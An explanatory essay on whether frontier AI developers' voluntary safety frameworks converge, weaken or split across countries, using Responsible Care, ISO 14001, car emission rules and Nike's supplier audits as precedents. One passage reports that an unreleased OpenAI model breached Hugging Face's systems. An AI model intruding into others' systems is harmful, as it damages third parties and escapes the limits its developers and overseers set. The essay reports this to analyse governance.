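# How voluntary AI safety commitments spread, weaken or split across countries

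## What voluntary AI safety commitments are and how company standards cross borders

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a safety promise that an AI company makes without being legally required to. The most detailed promises come from frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. These promises usually take the form of a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. No international law requires such a policy. Developers sell their models in many countries with very different laws, so their policies could become more alike, weaken under competition, or come to differ from country to country. Chemical firms, clothing brands and online platforms faced the same pressures earlier, and scholars of regulation have debated for about thirty years what happens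 to standards when business crosses borders.

### What a safety framework contains

METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, and the first developer piloted one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that existed by December 2025, most of which followed the pledges companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. All twelve describe safeguards on released models, some form of accountability, and a way to update the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the trained parameters that a thief could run without the developer's controls. The more demanding parts are less common. Nine policies contain capability thresholds, nine state conditions for halting a release, and eight state conditions for halting development.

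A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. For example, in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it can give a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The help must exceed what that person could have got from the tools available in 2021. Fixing the year matters because comparing each model with last year's would make almost every step look small. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model at this level until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. A higher threshold, "Critical", covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can engineer a threat from start to finish without human intervention. Safeguards for such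 a model must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

Other developers use similar words for somewhat different things. Microsoft and OpenAI both have a "Critical" level. Microsoft's includes models that significantly lower the barriers for a low-skilled person to make a known weapon, as METR's excerpts show, but OpenAI's has no such clause.

Companies act on their thresholds at least sometimes. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model might meet the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Another unreleased OpenAI model had already breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models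 Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI began rewriting its safety framework and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward.

Where no law applies, only a company's own staff and board can enforce its framework. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. An outsider who thinks OpenAI has misjudged a threshold can criticize it in public or take their business elsewhere, but cannot order it to withdraw a model or prevent it from changing the framework.

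California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so a company's own wording can become a legal duty. OpenAI now keeps two documents. It published a Frontier Governance Framework for its obligations in California and the European Union, and said that its Preparedness Framework would still include "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements" (OpenAI, 2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers harmful manipulation, which is not among the three categories that the 2025 Preparedness Framework tracks. The same promise may therefore be legally binding in California but depend on the company's goodwill in Indonesia. A promise still counts as voluntary if a law later enforces it, because the term describes how the promise began.

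### Three outcomes, and paper adoption

Convergence means that developers in different countries come to follow similar standards in practice. A race downward means that developers or governments lower their standards because they fear losing business to those with lower ones. A developer that drops a test because it proved useless therefore doesn't count. A split by regime means that standards differ according to local law, either within one company or between companies from different countries.

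One policy can have more than one of these outcomes if developers test for the same dangers everywhere but release models on different terms in each market. Whether countries' standards are becoming more alike is also a separate question from whether they are becoming stricter. Vogel and Kagan (2002), in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, point out that a race to the top or bottom can leave countries more or less alike, since some change quickly while others hardly change. They cite the political scientist Miles Kahler's test for whether a race to the bottom in taxation is complete, which is that no tax havens would remain because every country's taxes would already be equally low.

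Paper adoption is announcing or certifying a standard without changing what one does. It is easily mistaken for convergence because documents are public and easy to copy, while conduct inside a company is hard to see and hard to copy. A table of which policies contain a halting condition shows what companies have written, but not whether any of them would halt. Researchers who study regulation have long made the same mistake. Schneiberg and Bartley (2008), in *Organizations, Regulation, and Economic Behavior*, reviewed a large literature on the spread of new kinds of rules and complained that researchers had "barely begun" to study how those rules turn into practice.

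A sacrifice that the company would not otherwise have made, such as postponing a release, is better evidence. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 is stronger evidence than anything written in its framework. But a company whose model has just broken into another firm's systems has reasons to stop even without a published threshold.

### When governments agree and when they do not

Governments can produce hollow agreement too. Drezner, in *All Politics Is Global*, argues that the states with the largest markets still write the world's rules, and that the result depends on whether they want the same thing. He had the United States and the European Union in mind. The Internet Governance Project's *Drezner muffs internet governance* (2007), a review by critics of his chapter on the internet, lays out his four types compactly:

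| United States and EU | Other states | Resulting standards |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Do not strongly object | Harmonized: common rules that work |
| Agree | Refuse to go along | Club: the great powers avoid universal bodies and set rules in a smaller group |
| Disagree | Form blocs of allies around each | Rival: competing sets of rules |
| Disagree | Diverge widely among themselves | Sham: global principles that nobody can enforce |

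Harmonized standards produce convergence backed by states. Club standards produce convergence among members and possibly a split between members and non-members. Rival standards produce a split by regime, and sham standards are ones that governments adopt only on paper. For AI, the table needs another column for China, which has frontier developers and a large market, and each added power makes full agreement harder. The scheme also describes what states do, but companies may follow a common standard that no governments have agreed on, and most of the mechanisms below work that way.

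### Access to a strict market

When Congress was passing the Clean Air Act in the 1970s, California wanted an exemption that would let it set tighter limits on car emissions. In a radio report, Ma and Woods (2022) call this the prime example of the "California effect", the political scientist David Vogel's term for the spread of strict rules from one large market to other places.

Vogel and Kagan explain that a firm that wants to sell in a strict market must meet its rules. Once the firm has paid to comply, it saves money by making one product instead of two, and it gains an advantage if its own government imposes the same rule on local rivals that have not yet paid to comply. So it lobbies for the rule, often alongside campaigners who want it for its own sake. Scholars call such alliances "Baptists and bootleggers", after the preachers and smugglers who both benefited from alcohol prohibition.

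The effect is most likely when the strict market is large relative to the exporter's home market, when its rules are much stricter, and when compliance costs little compared with the value of access. It also works better for rules about products than for rules about how firms make them. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf observed that steel from a dirty furnace is indistinguishable from steel made with the most expensive emission controls. Similarly, a customer can notice that an AI model refuses questions about pathogens, but not how well the developer guards its weights or what it tested before its own staff used the model. Much of a safety framework is about process, and market access alone should do less to spread those parts.

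It is also unclear how far the original example generalizes. In *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, Fredriksson and Millimet (2002) looked at what industries in American states spent on reducing pollution from 1977 to 1994 and found "at best a minor role for California".

If this mechanism is at work, firms that sell in the strict market change their practices soon after its rule appears, while firms that do not sell there carry on as before. The exporters then ask for the same rule at home.

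### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a legal scholar, gave the idea a wider and more exact form in *The Brussels Effect* (2012), an article on how the European Union shapes business worldwide without treaties or coercion. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, lists five conditions, all of which a jurisdiction must meet:

1. It has a consumer market so large that global companies cannot afford to leave it.
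2. It has regulatory capacity, meaning institutions able to turn market size into influence.
3. It has the political will to set strict rules.
4. Its rules apply to inelastic targets, things that cannot move away. Consumers stay where they are, whereas capital can leave for a laxer place.
5. Production is non-divisible: companies find it better to follow one standard everywhere than to exploit laxer rules where they exist.

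The effect is *de facto* when companies apply the strict rule in places where the law does not require it, and *de jure* when other governments copy the rule into their own law. The *de facto* effect can lead to the *de jure* one, since companies that already comply have a reason to want the rule at home. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, add other reasons a government might copy the rule. It may think the European text is a good template, or the EU may promote the text in international bodies or attach it to trade terms.

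Bradford says that the fifth condition, which concerns divisibility, explains the most. Divisibility is how easily a company can follow a rule in one market but not in another. The obstacle may be legal. Companies cannot, for example, complete a global merger in one country and abandon it in the next. It may also be technical, or the company may lose the savings from large-scale production if it divides. Siegmann and Anderljung point to "early forking" in AI, where a rule that requires a change early in development forces the company to maintain two versions from then on.

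By this reasoning, some parts of a safety framework should spread across borders much more readily than others. A developer can switch a filter on or off according to the user's country, but removing data before training affects the model in every country unless the developer trains a second one. A developer can also use the same dangerous-capability test for every market. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, is hard to confine to one market.

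Where her conditions hold, Bradford expects the stricter regulator to prevail even during a great-power quarrel, and rival standards never to form. Drezner would expect the same quarrel to produce rival or sham standards. Neither can be right in every case, and much depends on whether companies can cheaply divide what the rule covers between markets.

Several writers doubt that the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, meets the conditions. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (Almada, 2025) argues that the Act may not be stricter than other laws on every point, that many governments lack the expertise to apply a copy, and that companies may lobby against it or build separate products. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, favors an account in which no regulator leads, and regulators facing an uncertain technology watch one another and borrow selectively.

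A *de facto* effect would show up as companies following the same practice in countries without such a law, starting when the strict rule took force, except where they could cheaply keep separate practices for different markets. A *de jure* effect would show up as foreign statutes that repeat the original law's definitions and risk categories. If Crum is right, the EU should also be borrowing from other jurisdictions' laws.

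### Buyers, investors and peers

Some companies could sell different versions of their products in different markets but choose not to. Bradford attributes this to reputation, since a firm may want a single global brand or may fear that customers elsewhere will think it protects them less carefully than it protects Europeans. Some companies similarly try to reassure investors by listing their shares on an exchange with tougher reporting rules, to show that they have nothing to hide.

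Pressure from buyers and investors works only on what they can see, so it is likely to improve published reports and visible safeguards more than internal security. Well-known brands and companies that supply cautious corporate clients are likely to respond first. The change would follow a scandal, a campaign or a new clause in purchasing contracts, with no change in the law around the same time.

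Governments and companies can imitate their peers without outside pressure. Imitation among governments is well documented. Schneiberg and Bartley describe a study of 17 European countries in which a state became more likely to set up an independent regulator as more of the others did so. Companies have similar reasons to copy. Borrowing a policy saves the work of designing one, and a firm that does what its peers do is harder to single out for blame.

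Shared vocabulary is the most obvious sign that companies have imitated each other's policies, but developers worried about the same pathogens might arrive at similar thresholds independently. Stronger evidence would be a policy that spreads through personal and professional ties, such as shared advisers or industry forums, to companies that no law or customer had pressed to adopt it. Imitation is also the mechanism most likely to lead companies to adopt a policy without following it, because the text is the easiest part to copy.

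### Forestalling law

An industry may write its own rules so that legislators feel less need to write stricter ones. These commitments can be sincere and can even work, but they appear while a bill is pending or just after an accident has made one likely. They cover the same issues as the bill with weaker requirements, and companies put less effort into them once the threat of legislation has passed.

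Lobbying most clearly distinguishes this from the California effect. A company that has already paid to meet a strict rule wants the law extended to its rivals, while a company that adopted a standard to head off legislation cites that standard as the reason no law is needed.

### Cost competition

In the remaining mechanism, which Vogel and Kagan call the "Delaware effect," governments instead lower standards to attract or keep business. American companies can incorporate in any state and do business in all of them, so states once competed for the fees by relaxing their incorporation rules, and Delaware won.

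Most scholars have found races to the bottom to be much rarer than their fame suggests. Vogel and Kagan cite Debora Spar and David Yoffie, who argue that multinational firms weaken rules only when four conditions hold together: their products or main inputs are interchangeable, differences between countries are large, they have little money tied up in one place, and moving costs little. Frontier AI developers meet these conditions only in part, since customers can often switch models easily but data centres do not move. Schneiberg and Bartley do report some downward pressure, for example on corporate tax rates, and a race in shipping that ended at "the regulatory middle".

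A race among AI developers would leave a fairly distinctive record. A company would loosen a safeguard soon after a rival released a model without it, and would name the rival as the reason. Companies would loosen their most costly safeguards first. Some frameworks may even include a competitor clause, which lets a developer relax a safeguard if rivals do not keep a similar one. The equivalent among governments is a regulator that weakens a rule after companies threaten to leave.

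Competition can also keep standards from rising. Vogel and Kagan mention the possibility of "political drag," in which governments decline to adopt protections their citizens want because they fear losing competitiveness, even where the fear is groundless. Existing rules don't change, so the evidence has to come from cases where lawmakers shelved bills, or companies dropped safeguards they had considered, and cited competition as the reason.

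## Environmental standards: chemical plants, ISO 14001 and pollution moved abroad

Some governments make factories report the pollution they release, so researchers can compare what companies promised with what their plants emitted. Nobody can yet do this for AI developers' safety promises. Much of this research concerns two voluntary programs that spread to dozens of countries, the chemical industry's Responsible Care code and the ISO 14001 certificate.

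### Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Polls also found that people did not distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant, so careful firms shared the blame for accidents at careless ones. Jennifer Nash compared American trade associations' environmental codes and found that they emerged only in industries that the public thought unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

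The chemical industry's code dates from the mid-1980s, and by 2000 it had versions in 45 countries, according to a case study by Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. In the United States it began in October 1989, when the Chemical Manufacturers Association made it a condition of membership. The association's members, about 180 firms, signed up to ten guiding principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices.

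The codes required members to run certain programs but let them choose their own targets. A member could meet the requirement for a waste reduction program by phasing out a dangerous solvent or by using less paper in its offices, as King and Lenox observed in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment, but no outsider had to check it. A board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel persistent offenders but had never done so, and antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another.

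Scholars disagreed about whether such a program could work. Optimists thought that firms would shame laggards in closed meetings, adopt new values and teach one another cheaper ways to cut pollution. Pessimists pointed out that each firm has a reason to leave the effort to others because the harm from failure falls on the whole industry, as Lenox (2004) notes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*. They expected dirty firms to join to disguise their records (adverse selection) and members to neglect the work because nobody was checking (moral hazard).

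King and Lenox tested these predictions with the Toxic Release Inventory, a government database to which American plants must report their releases of listed chemicals. They used the reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 chemical plants, which belonged to about 1,500 firms. Of these firms, 130 were in the program in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox measured improvement in three steps:

1. They added up each plant's releases of 246 chemicals, weighting each chemical by its toxicity. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.
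2. They estimated what a plant of the same size in the same branch of the industry would normally emit that year. The gap between this estimate and the plant's actual emissions showed whether it was dirtier or cleaner than its peers.
3. They averaged the gaps across each firm's plants, giving larger plants more weight. A firm improved if its average fell from one year to the next.

The researchers then compared how much members and non-members improved, allowing for differences in size, starting emissions, type of business and public visibility. They measured visibility by asking business students whether they had heard of each company.

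Large, well-known firms that depended heavily on chemicals were the most likely to join, as were firms that polluted more than their peers. Attracting dirtier firms is not in itself a flaw in the program, since they have the most to learn from it. But members then improved no faster than non-members, and in two of the four models they improved significantly more slowly. The other two were fixed-effects models, which compare each firm or plant only with itself at other times, and they showed no significant difference. Most members had joined at the start and stayed, so the fixed-effects estimates of membership's effect were based only on the few that joined late or left early. King and Lenox therefore advise caution about the claim that membership slowed improvement, but they are more confident that it did not speed it up.

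Over the same period, the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. After 1990 non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have turned critics' attention to the firms outside it. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) reported that Lenox credited the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

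The study has limits. Its models account for only a small part of the yearly changes in emissions, and toxic releases are only one of the things the codes covered. Members may also have reported their early emissions more fully than other firms did, which would have made them look dirtier by comparison than they were.

King and Lenox compare the program to a smoke screen. Firms left to themselves respond to criticism differently, which helps outsiders tell good firms from bad ones. When all of them belong to the same program, outsiders lose that information. A member that has an accident can even cite its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice.

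The industry responded in 2002 that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security program with third-party verification. King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that a federal report credited the research with directly helping to improve Responsible Care. He concluded that effective programs need impartial compliance checks and either pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

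### ISO 14001 and the theory of clubs

ISO 14001 has had outside checks from the beginning. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a non-governmental body whose members are national standards institutes, launched the standard in 1996. To be certified, a firm must have a written environmental policy, measurable targets, trained staff and a senior manager in charge. It must also promise to obey local environmental law, even where the authorities do not enforce it. An accredited auditor examines the management system before certification and again every year. According to *Signaling Environmental Stewardship in the Shadow of Weak Governance* (2013), setting up and auditing the system can cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per site. Still, more than 220,000 sites in over 150 countries held the certificate by the end of 2009.

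Like Responsible Care, ISO 14001 sets no limit on emissions. Auditors check that a plant has a system for managing pollution, on the assumption that a good system will reduce it.

In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash argue that companies pay for certification, rather than simply polluting less, because the certificate works like membership of a club. Economists call something a club good if one member's use of it leaves just as much for the others but outsiders can be kept out, as with a subscription television channel. Here the good is a reputation, which certified plants can share without reducing its value to each other, and which uncertified plants cannot claim. A company that cleaned up on its own might do just as much for the environment, but distant customers would have no easy way of knowing.

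The theory, developed at book length in *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (Prakash and Potoski 2006), also explains how a club can fail. If members can stay certified without doing the work, customers will eventually ignore the certification, and diligent members will have no reason to keep doing the work. Annual audits guard against this, and the cost of joining discourages firms that are not serious.

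Potoski and Prakash studied about 3,700 American facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved their compliance with government regulations. That is a better result than King and Lenox found for Responsible Care, but the two studies measured different things, and a plant can comply with every regulation while still emitting as much as the regulations allow.

### How the certificate crossed borders

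*Racing to the Bottom?* (Prakash and Potoski, 2006) found that trade encouraged the adoption of ISO 14001 where a country's major export markets had already adopted the standard. Critics of globalization had expected trade to push environmental standards down. The study tracked 108 countries over seven years, so it could relate changes in certification to each country's trade.

Foreign investment was associated with higher adoption of ISO 14001 only when it came from countries where certification was already common. *Investing Up* (Prakash and Potoski 2007) found this in a study of 98 countries, 74 of them developing, from 1996 to 2002. The total amount of foreign investment in a country did not predict how many of its firms held ISO 14001 certificates.

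A multinational brings its home country's practices with it, and these may not include ISO 14001 certification. Prakash and Potoski therefore warn that foreign investment can "perpetuate divergence" as well as raise standards. Suppose that two poor countries both double their foreign investment, one with money from countries where most large firms are certified and the other with money from countries where few are. Both have become more open to the world economy, but their practices have moved further apart, even though the second country need not have lowered its standards. Similarly, a country whose companies build on AI models from developers with no safety framework would come no closer to the safety standard by buying more of those models.

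*Signaling Environmental Stewardship in the Shadow of Weak Governance* later narrowed this finding. Using data on 129 countries from 1997 to 2009, it found that exports and investment encouraged certification only where regulatory governance was poor, as measured by corruption. Buyers who cannot see a distant factory judge it partly by its country's reputation. An honest exporter therefore gains more from a certificate in a country where factories are known for bribing inspectors than in one where inspectors are trusted.

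Large buyers such as General Motors, Ford and BMW also required their overseas suppliers to hold ISO 14001 certification. Governments would have had difficulty doing the same, because the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) restrict their power to refuse imports over how a factory made them, whereas private companies can set their own conditions for suppliers.

Unlike some other studies, Delmas and Montiel (2008) found no significant effect of trade on the adoption of ISO 14001 in the chemical industry across 113 countries. They found that experience with Responsible Care did increase adoption. Responsible Care apparently did little to reduce its American members' emissions, but it may still have made it easier for chemical firms elsewhere to take on the more demanding ISO 14001.

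### Certified plants that changed little

All these panels count certificates, so they don't distinguish cleaner factories from those that only acquired the paperwork. Aravind and Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, compared the environmental performance of certified and uncertified facilities and assessed how thoroughly the certified ones had implemented the standard. Overall, certified facilities performed no better than uncertified ones. Those that had implemented the standard well did perform better, but poor implementers were indistinguishable from uncertified facilities.

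ISO 14001 may have worked for the plants that took it seriously, or those plants may have been well run and cleaner to begin with, and so found the standard easy to implement. Either way, customers can't use the certificate to tell a good plant from a bad one, because both hold the same one. Ferron Vilchez (2016) argues that researchers should stop treating adoption as a yes-or-no choice, since managers can also adopt the standard symbolically.

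Other evidence is more favorable. *Which Types of Environmental Management Systems Are Related to Greater Environmental Improvements* (2020) links certified systems to improvements across a broader range of environmental problems than uncertified ones. Several older studies that it and similar papers build on also found that certified firms polluted less or complied better with the law. But the geographers Richard Perkins and Eric Neumayer, whose work on car emissions appears below, read the literature on private environmental codes as showing little or no benefit.

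Researchers may disagree partly because they studied different countries. Potoski and Prakash (2014), in *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law*, argue that the same certificate reduces pollution in some countries but not in others, depending on how strict domestic regulation is. If they are right, a finding from one country does not reliably predict the certificate's effect in another. Firms in two countries could follow the same documents and pass the same audits but still behave differently because their countries' laws differ.

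### Whether multinationals keep one standard everywhere

A multinational has reasons to run all its plants the same way. Redesigning equipment for each country costs money, and campaigners may attack a company that uses dirtier technology in poor countries than at home. But a company can also save money by meeting only the local standards where rules are weaker.

Investors do not seem to penalize multinationals for applying one strict environmental standard worldwide. Dowell, Hart and Yeung (2000), in *Do Corporate Global Environmental Standards Create or Destroy Market Value?*, compared American multinationals that did this with those that followed weaker local rules. The companies with one strict standard had a much higher Tobin's q, the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its assets. This counts against the idea that strict standards abroad cost shareholders money,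 but it does not show that the standards raised the companies' value, since profitable, well-managed companies can more easily afford them.

*Exporting Pollution* (Ben-David, Jang, Kleimeier and Viehs, 2021) examined how much carbon dioxide companies emitted at home and in each foreign country. Companies based in countries with strict environmental policies produced more of their emissions in countries with weaker policies. The pattern was stronger in heavily polluting industries and among poorly governed companies. Companies with stricter policies at home still had lower emissions worldwide, so the emissions that moved abroad offset only part of the reduction at home.

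Both findings can be true of the same company. It may run every plant to one standard and still build its most polluting plants where the rules are weak, because the standard does not determine which plants it builds or where. Even a well-run cement works emits far more than an office. Similarly, an AI developer could apply one written policy in every country and still choose where to do its riskiest work.

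Local conditions also affect how each plant applies the standard. *Stakeholder Pressures, EMS Implementation, and Green Innovation in MNC Overseas Subsidiaries* links pressure from customers and others in the market to the use of environmental management systems by multinationals' foreign subsidiaries. The link is stronger in host countries where institutions also push companies toward greener practices. A multinational's subsidiaries may share one policy, but they seem to put more work into it where local pressure is stronger.

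### Why car emission rules spread

Rules on car exhaust give the clearest evidence of standards rising through trade. In 1976, only the United States and Japan had adopted comprehensive limits that required catalytic converters. The number of countries with such limits rose to 46 by 2000 and 67 by 2009, including 36 developing countries. The European Union required its members to adopt them, but no worldwide agreement did. Saikawa (2013), in *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards*, found no country that had repealed its limits.

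Europe's first response to the American limits shows how export interests can shape a government's position. Germany and the United Kingdom, which exported many cars, proposed that Europe adopt the American limits. France, which sold few cars in the United States, vetoed the proposal, and Europe wrote its own, less strict limits.

To test whether exports mattered more widely, Saikawa used data on 129 countries from 1980 to 2000 and estimated each country's chance of adopting its first comprehensive limits in a given year. A country was more likely to adopt them if a larger share of its car exports went to countries that already had them, which is the California effect. Pressure also came from rival exporters. Countries that sold cars to few markets, or held only small shares of them, were more likely to adopt the limits. Saikawa explains this as vulnerable exporters trying to prove that they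 could make better cars. Pollution at home, measured roughly by carbon dioxide from transport, did not predict adoption.

Once a country has some limits, trade can also make them stricter. Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?*, graded the rules of up to 147 developing countries from 0, for none or very weak ones, to 4, for the equivalent of the European standard called Euro 4. They then calculated the export pressure on each country:

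export pressure on country *i* = the sum, over all its foreign markets *k*, of (car and parts exports from *i* to *k* × strictness of the rules in *k*)

A country therefore scores higher if it sells cars to strict markets than if it sells the same number to lax ones. In a comparison of countries in 2008, when this pressure was one standard deviation higher, the odds of having rules one grade stricter were about 90% higher. The relationship also held when Perkins and Neumayer followed the same countries from 1993 to 2008. Foreign investment in car manufacturing had a smaller effect in the 2008 comparison and none in the longer study, which had many gaps in its investment data. General openness to trade did not lead to stricter rules.

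Saikawa counted China among the countries that responded to export pressure, since firms with the necessary technology lobbied for the European limits and the government adopted them in 2000 over the opposition of other domestic firms. Saikawa and Urpelainen later argued in *Environmental Standards as a Strategy of International Technology Transfer* that exports could not explain China's rules, because its local manufacturers could not compete abroad. They proposed that developing countries with substantial foreign investment may adopt strict rules to obtain foreign companies' technology. On this account, a government can copy a foreign standard as industrial policy, even if it has no need to satisfy foreign customers.

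These results concern product standards. Under WTO rules, an importing country can refuse a car that fails its exhaust test, but a car that passes may still come from a polluting factory. Saikawa limits her conclusion to product standards that can act as trade barriers, and Perkins and Neumayer think a race to the bottom is more plausible for rules on how goods are made.

ISO 14001 partly gets around this problem. Although it is a production standard, it results in a certificate that a buyer can demand as easily as a customs officer can demand an exhaust test, which helps explain how it spread so widely through trade. But the certificate covers only a management system and, unlike an exhaust test, does not measure pollution.

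Even cars do not converge completely. Manufacturers often design a model for a group of similar countries and choose an engine that can meet the strictest rules among them. They fit different catalytic converters to suit each country's law, because the more effective ones cost much more. Perkins and Neumayer therefore expect standards to rise within such groups, but do not necessarily expect poor countries to catch up with rich ones. AI developers could similarly share one model across markets and add the more expensive safeguards only where the law requires them.

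### Standards that outsiders cannot inspect

Responsible Care and ISO 14001 suggest that many developers will publish policies on their internal safety practices, and that having a policy will be weak evidence of how a developer behaves. Developers with poor practices will have as much reason to publish one as careful developers, and perhaps more. Critics will focus on companies with no policy because they are the easiest to identify.

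Nuclear power offers a more hopeful precedent. American nuclear operators also set up a body to regulate themselves, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and King and Lenox cite research that found it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It had few members, and regulation limited the competition between them. It also had a federal regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which the researcher Joseph Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Frontier AI also has few companies, but they compete much harder than nuclear operators did.

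King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", such as a regulator, an independent certifier or a campaign group that publishes its findings. It is difficult for outsiders to become informed, however. King and Lenox could do their own study only because American law requires detailed reports from chemical plants, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries.

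Judging firms by outcomes would be harder still for the most serious dangers in AI. King and Lenox could measure toxic releases because plants produce them every year. They did not judge firms by accidents, which are so rare that a clean record is little evidence of how careful a firm has been. The theft of a model's weights, or the use of a model to make a biological weapon, would also be rare. A developer with weak safeguards could go for years without either, so an inspector would have to examine the safeguards themselves.

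## Labour codes of conduct in clothing and electronics factories

Since the 1990s, clothing and electronics brands have sent inspectors to check whether their suppliers' factories follow the brands' codes of conduct, which set rules on matters such as wages, working hours, safety and child labour. A brand applies one code to suppliers in dozens of countries, so researchers can use its inspection records to see how much factories' conduct varies under the same rules.

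### How a code works and where it breaks down

A brand writes a code of conduct, and its suppliers agree to follow it. Auditors then inspect the factories, and the brand places orders with suppliers that comply and drops those that do not.

Nike is the best-known example. At first it denied responsibility for conditions in its suppliers' plants, saying the workers there were not its employees. It wrote a code of conduct in 1992 and built up its inspections after scandals over low pay in Indonesia and child labour in Cambodia and Pakistan. *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2006) reports that more than 800 factories with over 600,000 workers made Nike's products, while Nike itself employed about 24,000 people.

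Some of the problems start when companies write the codes. The World Bank estimated in 2003 that companies had more than 1,000 codes. A factory that worked for several brands had to follow several of them, and some factories moved their fire extinguishers depending on which brand's auditor was coming.

Electronics companies agreed on a common text sooner than clothing companies did. The computer maker Hewlett-Packard wrote a code in 2002, and two years later it and seven other firms founded an industry coalition with a shared code. Fransen and Conzelmann (2015), in *Fragmented or cohesive transnational private regulation of sustainability standards*, compared four industries and found that a single scheme tends to emerge where a few firms dominate, business runs the scheme and the first standard is lenient. Frontier AI also has few firms. If its developers agree on common wording, it may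 be partly because that wording requires little of them.

Distelhorst, Locke and colleagues (2015) point out in *Production goes global, compliance stays local* that the electronics code protects the right to join a union and bargain collectively only "in accordance with local laws". Chinese law greatly restricts that right, so a Chinese factory with no independent union can pass.

Suppliers sign codes of conduct because they want the orders, but the terms of those orders can make the codes hard to keep. Esbenshade (2012), in *Review of Private Regulation*, describes brands that offer short contracts and rarely buy most of what a factory makes. They often set prices and deadlines that factories can meet only through low pay and erratic hours. A factory owner who pays for better conditions has little assurance that the brand will still be a customer next year.

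Inspection has its own weaknesses. Outside auditors depend on brands and factories for their fees and hope for repeat business. Nike brought auditing in-house after scandals over outside auditors, including one over the accounting firm Ernst & Young's audit of a Vietnamese supplier. Nike's most thorough audit took its staff 48 hours spread over several days, and they told the factory in advance.

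*Codes in Context* (Toffel, Short and Ouellet, 2014) examined 44,383 audits that one commercial auditing firm carried out between 2004 and 2009. The average audit recorded 6.4 violations. Audits the factory paid for recorded about two fewer violations than audits the buyer paid for, after allowing for country, industry and other differences. Better factories may be more willing to pay for their own audits, so lenient auditing may not explain the whole gap. Better-trained auditors also found more violations, which suggests that others missed some.

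Distelhorst and colleagues note that buyers seem willing to keep using factories that break the code. A brand can easily turn away a factory it has never used, and in 2004 Nike rejected 43% of the candidates it screened. But to drop an established supplier, a brand must find another that can deliver the same goods on time. Codes usually let the brand decide whether to drop a supplier, whereas the Bangladesh Accord, a later agreement on building safety, bound brands by contract.

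### What Nike's audits found

The final version of the Nike study, Locke, Qin and Brause (2007), covers suppliers in 51 countries from 1998 to 2005. Nike's main audit checked more than 80 items on hiring, pay, treatment of workers and communication with managers. Each item carried a weight, and a factory that met all of them scored 100.

The 575 factories with a score averaged 65, with scores ranging from about 20 to 90. Regional averages ran from 58 in South Asia, which in Nike's scheme included Indonesia, to 77 in the Americas. Factories scored higher in countries with a stronger rule of law, but this alone explained only 9% of the variation. A model that added factory size, ownership, industry and the factory's relationship with Nike explained 22%, which left most of the variation unexplained even though the factories shared one code and one team of auditors.

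Factories that Nike's staff visited more often scored higher. Locke and colleagues got the same result when they left out visits by compliance staff and counted only those by people who dealt with production, quality and purchasing, so monitoring may not explain the higher scores. They suggest that these factories had closer business ties with Nike and were learning to run more efficiently, which reduced the need for excessive overtime. Leverage did not seem to help much either, since factories that devoted more of their capacity to Nike scored worse.

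Nike's two measures of supplier progress gave different results. The 117 factories that went through the main audit twice raised their average score from 64 to 70. Nike's local compliance managers also graded each supplier from A to D, based on everything they knew about it. Of the 763 factories with more than one grade, 42% kept the same grade, 36% got a lower one and 22% got a higher one. Locke and colleagues suggest that factories learned to prepare their documents and coach their workers for the audit, but did not fool the local managers. Tougher grading may explain some of the decline, since Nike was demanding more of its suppliers during these years.

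The study found that many suppliers were no better after years of inspections by Nike, which had a strong interest in repairing its reputation. It covered only factories in Nike's program, so it cannot show what would have happened without any audits.

### One code in different countries

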